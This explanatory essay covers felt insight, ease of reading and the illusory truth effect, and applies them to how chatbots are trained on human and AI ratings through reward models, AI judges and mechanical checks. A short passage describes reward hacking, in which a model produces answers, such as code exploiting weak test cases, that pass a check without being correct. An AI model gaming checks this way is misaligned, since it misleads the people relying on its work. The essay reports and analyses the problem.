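# Felt insight and truth: why text optimised to seem profound can be empty, and how to test for it

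## Felt insight, truth and ratings: the basic ideas

Felt insight is a reader's feeling of suddenly grasping something important, whether or not they have grasped anything true. People often use this feeling, and related ones such as ease of reading, to judge whether a text is true or deep. This habit matters for chatbots because developers now train them on ratings of their answers, and a rater can reward an answer for producing the feeling without checking what caused it.

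Consider two sentences:

> Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty.

> Newborn babies require constant attention.

Both sentences come from Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. The opening sentence is a random string of buzzwords in correct grammar, and it makes no claim that anyone could act on or dispute. The one about babies is dull, but it is true and useful to new parents. In the study, 114 US residents rated statements of both sorts from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The impressive-sounding statements, half of them random and half vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, averaged 2.72, while the dull ones averaged 1.44. The low ratings for the dull statements are reasonable, since the question was about depth, not usefulness. But 2.72 is close to "fairly profound", which is generous for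 random or vague statements.

### Four properties of a text

A text can be true, informative, supported or felt as insightful. It is true if things are as it describes them. It is informative if it makes a definite claim that its reader did not already accept, and supported if it gives evidence or argument that makes the claim more likely. Felt insight is a fact about the reader's reaction. Each property can occur without the others:

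| Text | True | Informative | Supported | Felt as insightful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people in Norway own umbrellas." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The last train leaves at 23:14." (It leaves at 22:50.) | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Every swan we have seen was white, so all swans are white." (To a European reader in 1650.) | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." | No | No | No | Yes, for some readers |

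The train time is specific enough for a traveller to act on, but it is wrong, so the traveller would miss the train. Many sightings supported the swan sentence, and it contained nothing new to Europeans, but it was also wrong, as Dutch sailors learned when they found black swans in Australia in 1697. Unlike these two, the sentence about hidden meaning is neither true nor false, because it contains no definite claim.

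Readers who consult a text for knowledge want it to be true, informative and well supported. Substance here means the combination of all three, which is what a reader gets from a text that holds up when checked. Appeal is anything else that raises a text's rating, such as felt insight, good prose, length or a confident tone.

Chatbot developers have to deal with these distinctions in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring truthfulness, and counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. The joint count makes sense because a chatbot could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

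The four properties also differ in how hard they are for a rater to judge. Anyone can say immediately whether a text felt insightful. To find out whether it is true, the rater may need to look things up, run a calculation or know the field, and a rater with a few minutes per text will often not check at all.

### How a chatbot learns from ratings

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Developers have to train such a model further to make it answer a question and stop. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that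 people, or a model imitating them, rate highly.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the standard method with a system named InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors began by writing good answers to prompts, and the researchers tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked several answers (four to nine, according to Lambert) to each of about 33,000 prompts. Training needs a score for every new answer the chatbot tries, but the rankings covered only existing answers. So the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.

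A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the most common version, which Lambert derives in full, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training uses the recorded choices to adjust the reward model's weights so that chosen answers score higher relative to rejected ones. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, because adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities.

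Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternatives. Suppose two answers to a medical question give the same wrong dose, but one is much clearer. The contractor rightly picks the clearer one. The reward model then learns to favour clarity, and the data contain no record of the mistake both answers share.

In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then makes the word choices in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person rates the answers during this stage, so the chatbot is trained to score well on a prediction of what people would have preferred. Lambert describes that prediction as a proxy, at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs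 in use.

Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that adjusts the chatbot on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Another shortcut, best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. A developer can have it write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, so the text is still selected by its rating.

RLHF did what its designers wanted. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and other contractors who had produced none of the training data did so at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they do not equate those preferences with human values in general.

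### AI judges and mechanical checks

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers have therefore handed much of the rating to AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare texts. An AI judge can label the pairs that train a reward model, or it can replace the reward model and grade answers directly during training. Developers also use AI judges, on a larger scale, to evaluate finished models.

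Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, but bias does not. If an AI judge slightly favours some style of answer, that preference will run through the whole dataset and affect training.

Where nobody can check answers mechanically, developers mostly rely on pairwise preferences or rubrics, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that an AI judge uses to mark an answer. Rubrics can make a judgment more concrete, though much depends on the criteria. Lambert reprints one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One of its hard rules is that the answer "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery". Another of the ten criteria is clear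 and accurate communication, but none requires the judge to confirm that the artefacts exist.

An AI judge can also become more useful for training models without becoming more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared several ways of setting up AI judges and found that finer rating scales often led to better-trained models but did not consistently make the judgments more accurate.

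For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In Lambert's example, a chatbot is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts its final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For computer code, the program runs the code on test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, games with a winner and factual questions with an answer in a database.

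Computer-checked proof is the strictest case. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians or models write proofs that software can verify step by step. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a model writes whole proofs and its reward depends on whether Lean accepts them, so elegance can't make up for a gap. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim, 2026) goes further by using Lean's output to reward individual steps, which is possible because Lean also locates the earliest step that fails.

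Mechanical checks also have limits. The main one, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that a model may find an answer that passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak test cases. Lean is much harder to fool, but it only verifies a proof of the formal statement it receives. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* used another model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements, and a mistranslated problem can still have a valid proof. Lean also doesn't measure whether a result is informative, so it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

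### Two statistics: d and r

Studies of these questions report most of their results with two numbers. One is the standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. A d of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The difference in adult height between men and women is large, with a d of about 2, so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92 times in 100.

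The profundity ratings above are a second example. The impressive-sounding statements averaged 2.72 and the dull ones 1.44, a difference of 1.28 points. The standard deviations were 0.90 and 0.78, which combine to about 0.84, and 1.28 divided by 0.84 gives a d of about 1.5. *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed psychological data, explains how to convert d into the kind of probability used for height. Here, there is about an 86% chance that a random person's average mark for the impressive-sounding statements exceeds another random person's average for the dull ones. This figure is rough because the conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but nearly half of the participants gave every dull statement a 1.

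By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary, and notes that a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter greatly even at a d of 0.1. A bigger sample raises the t statistic, which researchers use to test whether a difference exists, but it does not make d bigger, as *Meaningful Associations Redux* explains.

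The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relation. In one study by Pennycook and colleagues, people's ratings of random sentences and of Chopra's tweets correlated at .88. If someone rated the random sentences one standard deviation above average, the best straight-line prediction is that they rated the tweets 0.88 standard deviations above average. In another of their studies, scores on a test of problems with tempting wrong answers correlated at −.33 with ratings of random sentences. People who did better on the test tended to find the sentences less profound, but there were many exceptions.

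*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that a reliably estimated correlation of r = .05 explains very little about any single event but may have consequences before long. This matters for training on ratings, because a slight preference for longer or grander answers would decide few individual comparisons but would still recur across tens of thousands of them.

The coefficient r ignores the overall level of the scores, which is a weakness whenever researchers compare AI judges with experts. If a judge marked every text two points higher than the experts did, including the empty texts, its scores would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

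### When does raising the rating raise the substance?

Training on ratings reliably raises ratings, but whether it also improves substance probably depends a good deal on what the rater can check. In one encouraging case, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising a given passage, where an answer should contain nothing that is absent from the passage. On these tasks, the rater can catch inventions by comparing the answer with the passage. A rater judging a proposal for a new experiment, an interpretation of a poem or a remark about the nature of consciousness has only the text and a reaction to it, so an answer can gain marks either by being better or just by producing a stronger reaction.

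## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Readers who have only a text and their reaction to it often judge it by how easy it was to read. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes two kinds. Perceptual fluency is the ease of recognising what is on the page, and conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what it means. A faded copy of a nursery rhyme is hard to make out but easy to understand, while a crisply printed tax code is the reverse.

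A sentence is easier to process when the reader has seen it before, when the print stands out sharply from the background, or when it uses short, common words, rhyme or familiar ideas. Ease also depends on the reader. Schwarz (2023) notes that a person's native language affects which words are hard to pronounce and which combinations of words feel familiar, and that colour vision affects how clearly print stands out.

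Most of the research is about repetition, which makes a sentence easier to read without changing a word of it.

### The repetition experiment

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge a mix of true and false statements, including the false "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the participants judged lists that mixed earlier statements with new ones. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, they rated the repeated statements, true or false, as more valid than the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

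Most later experiments follow a standard design, which Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, describe:

1. Participants read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia.
2. They wait for a period that can be minutes, weeks or even months.
3. They rate the truth of another list, in which about half of the statements are old and half are new.
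4. The researchers compare the average rating of the old statements with that of the new ones.

In a well-run experiment, researchers randomly choose which statements each participant sees early. The repeated statements are then no truer on average than the new ones, so repetition must cause any consistent gap in the ratings.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies, with 31,184 participants in total. The average Hedges' g, which is d slightly adjusted for small samples, was 0.57 before correction for small-study bias and 0.37 afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

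The correction is needed because small studies give erratic results, and those that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published. It estimates how much reported effects grow as studies become less precise, then uses that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Here it reduced the estimated effect by about a third. With a g of 0.37, one randomly chosen person's average rating for repeated statements would be higher than another's average for new ones about 60% of the time.

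The estimate also rests on some guesswork. Henderson and colleagues had given up on a meta-analysis because too many older papers left out the standard deviations needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing values, and their uncorrected average ranges from 0.46 to 0.75 depending on the formula and the estimates they use. Newer data are more complete. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes an open collection of the individual judgments from 59 studies.

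The size of the effect depends on the type of statement, how long participants first see it and what they do with it then. The second encounter with a statement brings the largest gain in belief, and EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* says that later encounters each add only a little, even in a study with up to 27 of them. A reviewer of the meta-analysis points out in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that the effect is also larger when the final list mixes old and new statements than when every statement is old. This suggests that readers respond less to how easy a statement is to read than to whether it is easier than the others in the list.

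Information about whether a statement is true makes the largest difference. The table gives Ye and colleagues' corrected estimates. A negative number means participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

| What participants learned | Number of effect sizes | g |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about truth | 287 | 0.43 |
| The statement came from a reliable source | 16 | 0.64 |
| The statement came from an unreliable source | 16 | −0.21 |
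| Wording such as "it is unlikely that..." | 10 | 0.01 |
| A label reading "false" | 5 | 0.27 |
| Later feedback that the statement was true | 7 | 0.75 |
| Later feedback that the statement was false | 7 | −0.90 |

People who read a statement and then learn that it was false can evidently remember and use that information. Simple "false" labels did not reliably reduce the effect, but this finding rests on five effect sizes, which are too few to settle the matter.

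These are averages, and people differ. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) analysed the judgments of 1,105 people in eight data sets. The great majority believed repeated statements more, but in five of the data sets a minority reliably believed them less.

### What repetition changes

The main explanation is that a reader notices that a sentence was easy to process, but not why, and takes the ease as a sign of truth. A rival explanation is that people remember having met a claim before and reason that it probably came from somewhere reliable. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, include both processes in one model. They found that repetition automatically makes a claim easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease.

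Another rival is Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, in which ease is a by-product. A statement brings to mind whatever a person's memory connects with its terms, and it seems true if many of these connections fit together. Reading a statement once creates or strengthens such connections, so more of them are in place the next time.

Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, found that people rate statements they can infer from what they have read as truer than new ones. For example, someone who has read that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, can infer that the Danube is longer than the Elbe. Ratings also rose for mistaken inferences, where the original statements did not support the conclusion. These results fit the theory of a network of connections in memory, but they do not rule out ease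 of reading as the cause, because an inferred statement reuses words that the participant has just read.

Repetition may change how people weigh the evidence for a statement, or just make them readier to answer "true". Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, investigated this with a diffusion model, which uses response times as well as answers. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that wanders randomly until it reaches an upper boundary, where the person answers "true", or a lower one, where the person answers "false". The drift rate, v, is the total's average speed towards "true". The starting point, z, represents bias, since a total that starts near the upper boundary needs little evidence to reach it. Nondecision time covers everything else, such as taking in the words and pressing a key.

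If the boundaries are at 0 and a, and the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of answering "true" is:

P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

When the drift rate is zero, this becomes z/a. If a is 2, a person with no evidence and no bias starts at 1 and answers "true" half the time. Moving the starting point to 1.2 raises this to 60%. Leaving the starting point at 1 and raising the drift rate to 0.2 also gives 60%, so we cannot tell bias from a change in the evidence by the answers alone. We can tell them apart by response times, because starting closer to "true" makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones, while drift from the midpoint leaves the two equally fast on average.

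In the first experiment by Stump and colleagues, 75 people judged statements ten minutes or a week after the exposure phase. Repetition raised the drift rate, moved the starting point towards "true" and shortened the nondecision time, and all three changes were weaker after a week. In a follow-up, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it. When the researchers modelled only the time spent on the answer, the bias towards "true" remained but the change in drift rate disappeared. That change returned when they added the time spent reading the question, perhaps because people begin to weigh the evidence while still reading.

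The shift in bias is the more secure result because it appeared however the researchers measured time. Repetition moved people faster towards "true" without giving them any new facts about the statement, so the higher drift rate does not mean that they weighed the evidence better.

### Knowledge and attention to accuracy

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, as measured by a knowledge check after the experiment. They concluded that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, even when they have the relevant knowledge.

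The dispute since then has been over whether people rely first on what they know or on how easy a statement is to read. Suppose a person knows enough to reject 80% of a set of false statements and guesses "true" for half of the rest, so that they accept 10% overall. Now suppose that repetition makes the person answer "true" because of ease 20% of the time. If knowledge comes first, ease can affect only the statements the person knows nothing about, and acceptance rises to 12%. If ease comes first, it can override knowledge, and acceptance rises to 28%.

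Fazio and colleagues favoured the model in which ease comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports that existing data fitted both models about equally well. Its two new experiments, with 324 people, were designed to separate the models and strongly favoured the one in which knowledge comes first. If that result holds up, knowledge protects people better than the title of the earlier paper suggests. It would still not help with unfamiliar claims, which are often why people consult a text.

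People's belief in a statement may depend more on what they do when they first read it than on what they know. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people read 60 statements about products with invented brand names. Some statements were labelled as advertising, some as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no source. After spending about 50 seconds on ten arithmetic problems, participants rated these statements and 60 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They gave the repeated statements higher ratings. The labels made no significant difference, so repetition raised the ratings of advertising claims about as much as those of scientific ones.

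The researchers then repeated the experiment with 519 other people. The only change was that participants had to rate the truth of each statement as they first read it. In the final test, they rated old and new statements about the same. The two groups were recruited separately rather than assigned to the tasks at random, which makes the comparison weaker, but several earlier experiments had found the same thing.

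Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement remember their verdict and can later use it instead of relying on ease. In support of this, participants who had judged the statements at first reading later gave slightly lower ratings to those labelled as advertising. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* suggests more simply that asking whether a claim is true reminds people that it may not be. Either way, the protection may be temporary. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week, even though participants had judged the statements at the start.

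The timing of the judgment matters. In almost all of these experiments, participants judge truth in the final test, yet the effect still occurs. Encouraging people to try harder may not help much either. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference, even when they had relevant knowledge.

### When ease is a reasonable guide

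Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that judging truth by ease of reading can be sensible, although the word "illusory" suggests a mistake. As Bell and colleagues explain the argument, people tend to choose trustworthy friends and reliable newspapers, so a claim they have met before is more likely to be true than a new one. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as a cue that people learn to use because it correlates with truth in their surroundings.

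Suppose that 100 true and 100 false claims are circulating about a subject. A reader with good sources has already met 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, and only those 50 feel easy to read. Of the easy claims, 80% are true, compared with 40% of the other 150. If the reader calls every easy claim true and every other claim false, 130 of the 200 judgments will be right, which is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

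The benefit depends on the sources. If the reader has met 10 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, the same rule gives 70 correct judgments, or 35%, which is worse than guessing. Experimenters usually repeat true and false statements equally often. This is like the reader having met 25 of each, in which case the rule does no better than chance. These experiments can show that people rely on ease, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary life.

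*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model. Trusting repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. If such a source repeats a statement, the first one is less likely to have been an error. This reasoning fails if the source is just copying itself, as an advertiser does.

The main weakness of the defence is that ease has causes other than truth. The reviewer quoted above accepts that ease goes along with good signs of truth, such as coherence, agreement with what one knows and agreement among other people. But the reviewer thinks people are insensitive to where the ease comes from, and may find a claim more credible because its font is easy to read. Agreement with prior beliefs is also only as reliable as those beliefs, since a person with mistaken views will find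 claims that repeat the mistake easy to process. Writers can produce ease deliberately, and raters may favour familiar text when they label training data for AI.

If people learn to connect ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by training people on statements that were false when the colour of the print made them easy to read and true when it made them hard to read. Participants then took ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition instead of colour.

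Later experiments suggest that the link is harder to undo than this. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* reports that people had more difficulty learning the reversal from repetition than from print contrast. A reversal learned from contrast also failed to carry over to repetition, contrary to Unkelbach's result. This failure would be hard to explain if repetition worked only by making sentences easier to read, so it gives some support to the rival accounts.

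People also do not seem to adjust much on their own when more of the statements they see are unreliable. Bell and colleagues labelled 20% of statements as advertising for some participants and 60% for others, and found no detectable difference in the illusory truth effect. An earlier study by Unkelbach and Stahl did change how people interpreted ease, but the researchers had told participants that every statement in the exposure phase was false.

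### Print, wording and rhyme

If ease of reading itself makes people believe a statement, any method of making text easier to read should make them at least slightly more likely to believe it. The evidence for this is much weaker for other methods than for repetition.

In 1999, Reber and Schwarz tested the effect of print contrast by showing people statements in different colours on a white background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants judged the legible statements true more often than chance, but not the yellow ones, which were hard to read. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no such effect in two online studies, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. They also did not replicate a 2008 finding that a sudden switch from faint to clear print raises belief. After combining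 their results with the published ones, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

This is some evidence against the simplest version of the fluency account, but it does not refute it. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points out that a fair comparison between contrast and repetition would need versions of each that feel equally easy to read, and a change of colour may produce a weaker feeling of ease than repetition does.

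Concrete wording has not reliably made statements more believable either. A 2010 study of 46 people found that they were more likely to believe "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than a version saying that the play "is by" Dickens. (Both are false, since Lessing wrote it.) Across all statements, the average difference between people's ratings of the two versions was 0.48 times the standard deviation of those differences. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

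The evidence that rhyme makes statements seem truer has held up better. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) asked people to judge unfamiliar sayings that either rhymed, such as "Woes unite foes", or had the same meaning without the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, although they found both versions equally easy to understand. Rhyme may therefore appeal to people more through its sound than by making the meaning easier to grasp.

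Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, found the same effect with 153 Croatian speakers and 50 little-known proverbs. One of the rhyming proverbs was *Tko ne ponavlja, taj zaboravlja* ("whoever does not repeat forgets"). The researchers replaced a word or two in each proverb with a near-synonym. This removed the rhyme from the rhyming proverbs, and their average rating fell from 5.28 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. The average for the other proverbs stayed at 4.96, so the change of wording alone did not lower ratings.

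Other participants received an extra sentence telling them to focus only on the meaning and ignore the style. In a 2000 experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, a longer instruction of this kind had eliminated the effect. Tonković and Marković conclude that theirs did not, because the two groups did not differ statistically significantly. But removing the rhyme lowered scores by only 0.09 points in the group with the extra sentence, against 0.24 in the other group, so the instruction may have reduced the effect by an amount the study was too small to detect.

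## The feeling of insight and how it can mislead

A text can be easy to read without producing a feeling of insight. Psychologists call this feeling an aha experience and have studied it mostly in people solving puzzles. Puzzles are convenient because the experimenter knows the solutions and can count how often the feeling comes with a wrong answer.

### What an aha consists of

In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students videos of 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. Whenever students had an idea, they rated how much it felt like an aha from 0 to 100, then rated six other aspects of the moment. Three of these predicted the aha rating for both right and wrong ideas: how pleasant the moment was, how suddenly the idea came and how certain the student felt. Surprise barely correlated with the aha rating (r = .07).

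Topolinski and Reber argued in 2010 that an aha is a jump in fluency. A problem that was hard to think about suddenly becomes easy, and the ease feels pleasant and seems like a sign of truth. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen reply in *The Eureka Heuristic* that fluency cannot explain why some ahas are so much stronger than others. The mathematician Andrew Wiles fought back tears when he described the moment he saw how to complete his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reaction that clear print does not produce. Whatever causes an aha, having one differs in practice from reading fluent text. It can come after an hour of difficult reading, and a railway timetable can be fluent throughout without producing one.

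An aha is also different from understanding, which people can show by explaining something or using it in a new case, though philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires. A student who checks a proof line by line may understand it without an aha. Some of Danek and Wiley's students had strong ahas about tricks they had got wrong.

Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, suggest that people infer an aha from several cues, such as how fast the answer came and how good it felt. They gave 377 students four puzzles with matchsticks or coins, which usually tempt people into a wrong first move. Aha ratings were highest among students whose first move was already correct. If an aha marked the moment when someone sees a problem in a new way, the ratings should have been highest among those who started wrongly and recovered.

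### How often insights are right

*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments with timed puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, participants saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had about 15 seconds to find a word that forms a compound with each of them ("apple"). After answering, they said whether they had reached the solution by insight or by deliberate analysis. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* reports that 94% of the insight answers to word puzzles were correct, compared with 78% of the analytic ones. For puzzles with a scrambled picture, the figures were 78% and 42%.

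Salvi and colleagues think that answers reached by insight are more often correct than those reached by analysis because unconscious work on a puzzle produces either a finished answer or none, while someone who is analysing can stop halfway and guess. The timing of the mistakes supports this. In word puzzles, 34% of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, against 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from analysis. Some of the difference in accuracy between insight and analysis is therefore due to rushed guesses.

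A larger study, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, tested more than 400 people and found the same advantage for insight but much lower accuracy. Insight answers to three-word puzzles were correct 63% of the time, and analytic answers 38%. On another type of puzzle, the figures were 38% and 19%, so insight answers were twice as likely to be right but still usually wrong.

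The magic tricks show the same thing. The students gave 1,778 answers, of which 654 (37%) were right. Aha ratings averaged 66.5 for right answers and 52.3 for wrong ones, so the feeling carried some information. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong answers were rated above the average right answer. Danek and Wiley do not say how many right answers were above that average. If about half were, then 327 of the 744 answers rated above 66.5 were right (44%), compared with 32% of the rest. A strong aha would then be a reason to take an idea more seriously, but not to believe it.

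Another difficulty is that researchers usually define the aha for their participants, and the definition often includes being fairly confident without having to check. Some of the link between ahas and accuracy may therefore arise because confident answers are more often right. Laukkonen (2018), in *The Phenomenology of Truth*, tried to record the feeling before people had time to reflect on their answers, by having them squeeze a grip sensor the moment they felt an insight. The squeezes still predicted correct answers on problems that people solve largely without knowing how. Firmer squeezes predicted them better, although nobody had told participants to squeeze harder for stronger insights. These results make later reflection an unlikely explanation for the link, but they cannot fully separate the aha from confidence, since certainty is part of the feeling.

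### A shortcut for choosing among one's own ideas

People usually cannot observe the mental work that produces a sudden idea, so they cannot check it either. *The Eureka Heuristic* proposes that the feeling of insight stands in for the missing check. The theory has four steps:

1. A person accumulates information, experience and beliefs about a subject.
2. Below awareness, the mind combines this material into new patterns.
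3. A solution enters awareness suddenly, with a feeling of insight that is stronger the better the solution fits what the person already knows.
4. The person takes a stronger feeling to mean a better idea.

On this theory, the feeling is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Yitang Zhang, who proved a famous result about the gaps between prime numbers, said he knew at once that his key idea would work, though he then needed months to verify it. He had decades of mathematical knowledge to draw on. Such stories are also a biased sample, because people seldom write about insights that failed. The mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions, said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Laukkonen and colleagues call it the "insight fallacy" to conclude that an idea is true solely because it came with a feeling of insight.

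The feeling may also be less reliable for work with no single right answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, participants described their most creative idea of the day, said whether it had felt like an aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

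| Ideas | First rating | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues suggest this is because physicists, unlike writers, can test their ideas against problems with definite solutions. Mood could explain part of the drop, since a cheerful writer might both report an aha and rate the idea generously, then rate it lower on an ordinary day. The aha ideas were also still rated slightly higher than the others after six months. But McGuinness and colleagues found a similar bias in a second, laboratory study. When people had to come up with creative ideas, the strength of an insight predicted their own ratings of those ideas far better than it predicted objective ratings.

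### Unscrambling a word inside a claim

In all these studies, the feeling of insight came from the idea people were judging. To test whether the feeling itself affects belief, researchers have to produce it in some other way and pair it with a claim that didn't cause it.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, used anagrams to study the feeling of insight. Laukkonen's thesis describes the procedure. Participants saw a claim with its key word scrambled, such as "There are more than 100,000 craters on the nomo", and had 20 seconds to unscramble it. If they failed, the computer showed them the word. They then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and said whether they had felt an aha. Half of the 26 claims were true. A third of the 300 people recruited did this task, and the others rated the same claims without anagrams.

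People gave higher ratings to claims whose anagrams they had solved, whether the claims were true or false. The largest difference was between claims with and without an aha moment (d = .629). This d comes from comparing each person's ratings with their own, so if the differences follow a bell curve, about 74% of people rated their aha claims higher on average. The comparison included only the 69 people left in the anagram group after exclusions. Among solved anagrams alone, claims with an aha moment averaged 7.2 and claims without one averaged 6.31.

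Prior belief could explain both the solving and the rating, because someone who already believes that the moon has many craters will find it easier to unscramble "nomo" and will also rate the claim as true. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but the evidence there was weaker. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly. For the anagrams that most people solved, the anagram group's ratings averaged 7.03, against 6.57 for people who only read the claims, a difference just short of statistical significance.

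Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with two samples of 1,500 Americans and claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" (with "illusion" scrambled as "oinliusl"). Claims with an aha had an average rating of 7.21 in the first sample and 7.34 in the second, compared with 6.35 and 6.52 for claims without one. The published effect sizes, 0.23 and 0.25, are much smaller than .629 mainly because they divide by a different and larger measure of spread. Among solved anagrams, claims with an aha were rated 0.8 to 1.0 points higher in both samples, about the same difference as in the earlier experiment.

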